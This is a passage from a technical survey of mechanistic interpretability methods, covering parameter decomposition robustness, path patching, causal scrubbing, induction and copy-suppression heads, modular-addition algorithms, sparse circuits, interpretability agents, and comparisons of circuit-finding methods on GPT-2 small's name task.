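VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested under the conditions they were trained in. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained on the clean stream raised the loss by 0.23 when tested on it, against 0.42 for VPD. They did far worse in the other condition. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that transcoders trained this way learn to correct for one another's errors as well as imitate the MLP blocks. A researcher labelling their features would partly be labelling those corrections. VPD's steadier results are evidence that its pieces stay closer to the original computation, though VPD also had the advantage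 of being trained with many different combinations of pieces removed.

### Failure under longer adversarial searches

VPD's central requirement is that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Testing only random combinations is misleading. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, the decompositions held up on average, but an optimiser could still find combinations that made the output worse than random. With the adversarial loss included, the result depends on how long the optimiser searches. The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original model's.

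| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. By 160 steps, removing only parts that VPD classifies as unimportant makes the model worse than uniform guessing.

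Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms that they would still like to call unimportant add small amounts of noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the output. To prevent the adversary from exploiting noise on individual inputs, their evaluation makes it use the same settings of r for a whole batch of 128 sequences. By that reasoning, the collapse at 160 steps probably reflects systematic faults in the decomposition more than chance noise. They expect that better training can make VPD substantially more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. For now, a causal importance of 0 is good evidence that a subcomponent can be removed along with a random selection of others,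 but much weaker evidence that it can be removed along with a deliberate selection, such as one a researcher makes when editing a model.

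## How is a unit's function established by reverse engineering?

Researchers use reverse engineering to try to explain, step by step, how units produce a behaviour. They usually start from a behaviour that is easy to measure, such as repeating a phrase, and use ablation or patching to find the units involved. They then examine those units' weights and write down an algorithm the units could be carrying out. They can test the algorithm's predictions on new inputs and new interventions.

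The two-neuron example is small enough that we can read all its weights. One neuron at its usual activation of 1 can't pass the output's threshold of 1.5, so y is an AND of the two neurons, (A or B) and (A or C). When concepts occur one at a time, only A satisfies both. The weights also let us predict what happens on inputs outside the data. If B occurred alone with the value 2, h1 would be 2 and y would be 1, so the output is an AND only while the activations stay at 0 or 1.

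Neither neuron's function can be stated without describing the unit that receives its output. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same two neurons would make y positive for any of the three concepts. If the output were h1 − h2, it would separate B from C. In all three networks h1 responds to A or B, but it contributes to a different computation in each.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

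Activation patching can show that a head matters without showing which later units use its output. Path patching tests one connection, from a sending head to chosen receivers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used it to find the circuit for the names task, gives this procedure:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receivers compute.
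3. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receivers to those recorded values, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through one of them. The MLP blocks still recompute, so routes through them count as part of the connection. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits. Researchers usually work backwards, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly and then the heads that feed those. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns the method into a formal way of stating where a behaviour is located. But path patching only identifies important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, and researchers still have to work out what those heads compute.

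Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests the resulting explanation. Any explanation of a unit implies that some differences between inputs are irrelevant to the unit's function. The researcher therefore replaces each unit's activation with its value on another input that is the same in the relevant respects, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

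Suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 each indicate only whether A is present. B and C should then be interchangeable for both neurons. But if the input is B and we replace each neuron's value with the one it takes on B or C, chosen independently at random, both neurons are 1 a quarter of the time and y wrongly rises to 1, so the claim fails. If the claim is that h1 indicates "A or B" and h2 indicates "A or C", no permitted swap changes y.

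An explanation can also pass the test by being vague. If it treats every detail of the input as important, it permits no swaps and so can't fail. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as how well it does on the test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the test to a model that checks whether parentheses balance, and to induction in a small language model.

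### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". It completes A B … A with B, even when A and B are random tokens. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered such heads in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then gave a definition that applies to larger models and proposed that these heads are responsible for most of a model's learning from context.

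One head can't do this alone. In a one-layer model, a head's attention score depends only on the current token and the token it might attend to, along with their positions. What makes B the right token to attend to is the token before it. The mechanism therefore uses two heads in successive layers:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of B now also carries the information that A came before it.
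2. The induction head compares the current token, A, with this copied information at every earlier position, and attends to B's position because it matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

The weights must meet one condition for the match and another for the copying. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, the vector that enters the residual stream, and let P be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's attention score from position i to position j then contains the term

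e(t_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e(t_{j−1}).

The QK condition is that this term is large when the current token t_i matches t_{j−1}, the token before position j. The OV condition is that attending to a token raises that token's own logit, which depends on the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E holds all the embeddings. Both conditions concern matrices that relate tokens to tokens, and mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign that such a matrix maps tokens back to themselves. All the induction heads in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied met both conditions.

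These weights are much harder to read in models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where word statistics are no help. To compute the prefix-matching score, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. To compute the copying score, they measure how much of the head's positive effect on the logits goes to the attended token, then rescale the result to between −1 and 1. A third score, average attention to the preceding position in ordinary text, identifies previous-token heads.

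Prefix-matching scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

A high score doesn't show which mechanism an induction head uses. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies its position instead of its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms complete the pattern, but the earlier head has a different function in each.

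In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much of the two heads' effect the simple description captures. Scherlis replaced the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the head. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the first head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in models without MLP blocks.

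### The copy-suppression head

Tests on random tokens isolate one behaviour, but they don't show what else a head does. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the main role of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small across ordinary web text. They claim that when earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

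McDougall and colleagues found support for both halves of the claim in the weights. They used the OV circuit to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They then used the QK circuit to calculate where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was the same token. The match was much weaker when the query contained a token the model had read instead of one it was predicting. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

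They then removed everything the head does except the proposed mechanism. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. With D as the average KL divergence from the original predictions,

effect explained = 1 − D(only the mechanism kept) / D(head mean-ablated).

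The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the attended tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in the head's output. On the 1% of predictions where ablating the head made the most difference, the mechanism explained 88.1%.

The ablation keeps the head's real attention weights on the remaining tokens, so these figures don't show that the account predicts how strongly the head attends. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is.

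The copy-suppression account explains why researchers studying narrow tasks had found heads that consistently pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In the names task, the right answer is a name that appears in the prompt and that other heads already promote, so a copy-suppressing head lowers that name's score. Someone who saw only those prompts might conclude that the head's function is to oppose correct names. The account also implies that removing the heads that promote the name should weaken the suppression, which would partly make up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

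### Modular addition

A small network trained on one task allows a much more complete account. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that it adds numbers as rotations, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock:

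1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers turn these into waves in the sum a + b, using the angle-addition rules of trigonometry. At each frequency, for example, the cosine for the sum is the product of the two numbers' cosines minus the product of their sines.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a logit close to Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), where each α_k is a fixed coefficient.

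Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would reach 0.998. The five cosines all peak together only at the right answer, so it scores clearly higher than any wrong answer.

The account assigns a function to 433 of the 512 neurons. For each of these, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. A list of the inputs that most activate such a neuron would be a scattered set of number pairs, and the pattern appears only when someone checks whether activation varies periodically with the inputs. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

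Ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, encode the answer. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. This is stronger evidence than the induction and copy-suppression studies provide, because the proposed mechanism works better alone than with the rest of the network's activity.

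Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to study training. The network memorises its training examples first and becomes accurate on new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. When they measured the loss using only the five frequencies, it began falling well before the jump, so the mechanism had been forming gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed low.

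### A different algorithm in similar networks

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. A network with constant attention weights also arranged its number embeddings in circles but used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of a + b, which is enough to identify the sum. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide. For one frequency w, the logits are

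Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the centre as their midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, though the sums differ. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle of embeddings, the constant-attention network failed at particular values of a − b and the ordinary network did not. The Pizza algorithm also treats a and b symmetrically, so an output's gradients with respect to their embeddings should be the same. The average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary network.

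The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits for each of its three main circles. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though that network doesn't use the Clock. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken 75% as a partial success and attributed the rest to noise. The 76.9% for copy suppression measures something different and comes from an intervention, but there could also be a rival explanation for that result.

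The number of algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza networks with a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors.

The choice of mathematical tools can determine whether a network appears to have a readable algorithm. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, and since gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ, multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Under a Fourier transform over these exponents,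 the embedding uses few frequencies and the neurons fall into clear groups.

### Reading weights without a narrow task

The studies above began with a chosen behaviour, but Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, searched the first layer of GPT-2 small for neurons that respond to the general character of a text. Six heads in that layer spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so Gibson approximates their combined effect on a neuron as a weighted sum of fixed contributions, one for each token in the text. Gibson computes these contributions from the model's weights, using one sample text to set the scale of the attention. For neuron 704, tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" have the most positive contributions, and "color", "center" and "Texas" have some of the most negative. Gibson labels it a detector of Commonwealth versus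 American English. Gibson found hundreds of such neurons, including some that weren't active on the sample text. The method covers only the first layer, where heads read token embeddings directly.

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while ablating the circuit itself severely damaged performance.

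One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value from that position. As in the two-neuron example, each neuron's role becomes clear only from the unit that uses its output. The circuit uses nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

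A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. Both the model and dense models of similar ability made this error. This is unusually good evidence for a mechanistic account, because the account predicted a failure in models that the researchers had not reverse engineered.

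Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain frontier models fully. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had picked tasks that looked simple. They say full confidence in the circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing, because mean ablation is an imperfect test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

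### AI agents as analysts

AI agents could do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose algorithms were known in advance. For each head or MLP block, the agent inspects activations, proposes a function, writes code for an intervention that could refute it, and tries again if the proposal fails. It then assigns the component one of five general roles, describes it in words, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

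| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.6 on them. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. More of their failures came later, from incomplete tests, code errors or hypotheses they never resolved.

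Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Success on a published circuit is weaker evidence, because a model may have memorised the answer from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines the practice of scoring agents by whether they replicate published findings, and proposes a measure based on whether components function similarly.

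According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current mechanistic tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not yet clearly helped interpretability agents.

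## Do the methods pick out the same attention heads?

Researchers have applied all four families of methods to indirect object identification in the same model, GPT-2 small, so the results can be compared directly. In this task, the model is given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of such prompts, with an average difference of 3.56.

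### The circuit found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* explains this behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice and copy the other one. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John".

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
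| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "and" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the "and" after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
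| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Promote "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the logits. Their altered prompts used three unrelated names, with none repeated. Patching the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits lowered the logit difference, and patching it from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They found the S-inhibition heads by patching paths into the name movers' queries. They then found the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads, and the previous-token heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys.

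The researchers needed further tests to establish what the heads in most classes do. For the name movers, they passed the residual stream at each name through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On repeated random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker. It comes from their attention patterns, and the researchers did not check whether their weights detect matching tokens.

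Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit left a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the original. However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Leaving out heads that lower the right answer's logit raises the logit difference, which can hide the absence of heads that help.

A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two. If the circuit is complete, they should still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that made them differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's whole logit difference. The circuit therefore omits heads that the model can use for this task.

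### Automated patching

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the search for important connections. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with every connection in the model and visit the units from the output back to the input.
2. At each unit, replace what one incoming connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
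3. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the connection.

On the names task with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 found by hand. The nine include name movers and S-inhibition heads and are enough to perform the task. The ACDC paper is inconsistent about whether they also include previous-token heads.

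ACDC missed the negative name movers until Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.004, which also added many heads outside the hand-made circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead of preserving the predictions, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit increases the logit difference.

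ACDC can also miss redundant heads. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second then stops the job, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the search therefore determines which head enters the circuit.

### Gradient attribution

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the same connections with gradients. Connections leaving name movers mostly had negative scores, meaning that corrupting them should lower the logit difference, while those leaving negative name movers mostly had positive scores. They ranked connections by the absolute value of the score, so a connection that harms performance can rank as high as one that helps, and gradient attribution therefore finds negative name movers, which ACDC tends to miss.

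It identifies the earlier classes less clearly. Scores for connections leaving the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. This may be partly because Conmy and colleagues' version of the reference circuit joins every head in one class to every head in the next, giving 1,041 connections, many of which may have little effect. Gradient errors may also contribute, because the earlier heads act largely by changing where later heads attend. Head 4.11, which attribution patching underestimated in Zhang and Wang's test, belongs to one of these classes.

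The label for head 4.11 also varies. Zhang and Wang describe it as responding to repeated tokens, while *Interpretability in the Wild* calls it a previous-token head. The previous-token label describes where the head attends, and the repeated-token label may reflect its contribution to the induction heads, which respond to repetition.

Syed and colleagues found that, on average across three tasks, gradients recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC did. Close agreement with patching doesn't explain this result, because on a task about completing Python documentation, the R² between gradient estimates of patching effects and the measured effects was only 0.27.

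In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on the names task and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked units with 15 heads from the hand-made circuit. They also measured how much of the behaviour each circuit recovered under patching, and how much remained when they set everything outside the circuit to zero.

| Method | Hand-found heads in its top 15 | Score under patching | Score under zero ablation |
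|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Edge attribution along an adaptive path | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The three gradient methods largely agree with the hand-made circuit. ACDC did poorly at least partly because the set-up forced its variable set of connections into a fixed number of units.

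Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the network. It shares no heads with the hand-made circuit but has high scores, which Seth and colleagues present as a faithful selection with different components. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the scores apply to circuits that keep about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, while the overlap was measured on only the top 15. The larger circuits could contain most of the hand-found heads.

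The hand-made circuit lists only heads, so the 12 MLP blocks among this method's top 15 units could not have matched it. *Interpretability in the Wild* left the MLP blocks intact throughout its main experiments. In a preliminary check, the model still did well when any one MLP block other than the first was removed, but it failed when all the later blocks were removed together. The MLP blocks therefore matter, and this method isn't necessarily wrong to rank them highly.

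*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also uses the hand-made circuit as the ground truth, but this is an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that human-made circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones, so a method can score lower for correctly differing from the circuit.

### What the heads pass to one another

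Two methods can both identify an S-inhibition head as important without showing what information it passes to the name movers. It could pass on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. *Interpretability in the Wild* separated these signals by replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on prompts in which one or both signals had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

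| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. Reversing only the position signal makes the model favour the wrong name, but reversing only the name signal does not. The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p (position) and t (name) are 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 0 for an unrelated name.

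The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position encoded in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%. The induction heads here therefore give later heads the position where "John" first appeared, rather than completing a pattern.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, approached the same question by first building supervised dictionaries, with features for the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the names appear. These features reconstructed the activations well enough for the task, and editing them changed the model's behaviour as intended. Many parts of the circuit carried the repeated name and the order together. The queries of name mover 10.0 also carried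 the other name, which is the right answer. A likely reason is that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written the answer to the residual stream at that position. If so, 10.0 may not find "Mary" purely by avoiding "John", contrary to what the hand-made account suggests.

SAEs found interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionaries did. Sometimes an SAE learned only the stronger of two relevant signals, even when the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. SAEs also split a two-way distinction, such as the order of the names, into many features that were harder to interpret. A researcher relying only on SAE features could miss a signal the model uses or mistake one signal for several.

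In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined head outputs of each layer in GPT-2 small. With attention weights held fixed, each feature's input is a sum over heads and earlier positions, so they could trace it to the heads and tokens it came from. They found families of features for duplicate tokens, for predicting names in the context and for copy suppression, which correspond closely to three of the hand-made classes. Features found in the circuit also had causal effects on the task. Dictionary learning therefore supports the hand-made account of what several classes of head compute, although its units are not heads.

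Singular vectors describe the connections themselves. Let O be the OV matrix of an S-inhibition head and Q the QK matrix of a name mover. If the S-inhibition head attends to the second "John", whose residual vector is s, with weight a, the name mover's attention score for position j includes

a (O s)ᵀ Q x_j = a Σ_k σ_k (v_k · s)(u_kᵀ Q x_j),

leaving out normalisation and the division by √d. Each term is a possible channel. The first head reads v_k and writes u_k, and the second responds to u_k in its query.

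Ferrando and colleagues describe an older measure of how strongly two heads connect, the size of the product of their matrices divided by the product of the matrices' sizes. This measure averages over every direction, so it can be low even when one narrow channel is strong. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined the singular directions separately and found that heads communicate through low-rank channels. It used the weights alone to predict connections that earlier studies had described. This is good evidence that those connections exist, but not an independent search for the heads, since the connections were already known. Franco and colleagues' work on Pythia-160M was not an independent search either, because it began with heads already linked to the names task.

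### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads contribute most directly to the right answer. The drop was small because other heads changed their output. The negative name movers lowered the right name's logit less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. Heads that had contributed little became the main contributors, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers.

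This compensation is called self-repair, and it is the same phenomenon as the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues measured in whole layers. If removing a set of heads takes away a direct contribution D and later units make up R of it, an ablation shows only

fall in logit difference = D − R.

The name movers have a large role under direct attribution, which measures D, and a small one under ablation, which measures D − R. Both measurements can be correct, because direct attribution describes the intact model, while ablation includes the model's response to the ablation itself.

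The eight backup heads don't all work the same way. Before the ablation, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the first "John" and one attended to the second. A backup head is defined by what it does after other heads are removed, so a test on the intact model can't establish that a head is one. The number of backup heads is also partly arbitrary, since it depends on a 2% cutoff for their effect.

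Some of the repair follows from functions the heads already have. The negative name movers are copy-suppression heads, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues observed the Hydra effect in models trained without it.

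### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Self-repair makes different kinds of measurement disagree, but the same circuit can also score differently under two kinds of ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* avoided zero ablation because it gave noisy results. The paper instead used mean activations from prompts with three different names, since means over the original prompts would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. Its figure of 87% therefore depends on which information the researchers chose to remove.

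Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. In *CircuitKIT*, edge attribution along an adaptive path scores higher than contextual decomposition under patching (1.00 to 0.89) but lower under zero ablation (0.22 to 1.00). Seth and colleagues also applied edge attribution with integrated gradients to the names task in six models. The resulting circuits all scored between 0.91 and 1.00 under patching, but under zero ablation their scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2.

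The choice of ablation can also change which heads and connections a search finds. Conmy and colleagues measured how well three methods separated connections in the hand-made circuit from all others. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Corrupted activations | Zero activations |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Subnetwork probing (a learned mask) | 0.823 | 0.486 |
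| Head importance scores (gradients) | 0.789 | 0.792 |

ACDC performs best of the three methods when ablated activations are replaced with corrupted ones, but close to chance when they are replaced with zeros. The gradient method performs about the same in both cases, so it ranks last with corrupted activations and first with zeros. A claim that one method finds the names circuit better than another is therefore incomplete without the type of ablation used.

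### Rankings across tasks and models

Arora and colleagues ranked every attention head and MLP block with Matryoshka attribution and several other methods, instead of comparing short lists of heads. They then averaged the correlations between the rankings over the tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. These include the names task in four models, as well as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

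The gradient methods that performed poorly on the benchmark gave clearly different rankings from Matryoshka attribution for MLP blocks, but not for attention heads. The stronger methods, including learned masks and patching one unit at a time, gave rankings similar to Matryoshka attribution's for both. These results are averages over tasks, which can hide errors about particular heads, such as 4.11, but they suggest that the choice of method usually matters less for heads than for MLP blocks.

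Errors in the weaker methods probably cause the disagreement about MLP blocks. Simple gradient scores only approximate the results of patching one unit at a time, and those results agree with the stronger methods. On the names task, relevance patching's changes to the backward pass helped more for MLP blocks than for attention heads, which fits this explanation. The hand-made circuit contains no MLP blocks, so it can't be used to check which ones matter.

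## Do neurons and learned features give the same account of a behaviour?

For the names task, researchers could compare methods by checking which heads each one found. They can't match neurons with learned features like this, because a feature usually involves many neurons. They can still compare how many neurons or features each account needs to explain a behaviour, what steps those units carry out, and whether changing them has the expected effect. Researchers have done this for two behaviours, making a verb agree with its subject and naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

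### The agreement benchmark

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) sets up a benchmark with four kinds of sentence. Each example pairs two openings that differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, and the model has to choose the right verb form.

| Sentence type | Opening and verb | Changed opening and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
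| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the last two types, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "do" instead of "does".

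Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The SAEs failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance, so the researchers added the remainder at each point as an "error node". They scored features, error nodes and neurons with integrated gradients and kept the highest-scoring. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing a few of the top feature nodes eliminated the performance, but the researchers had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

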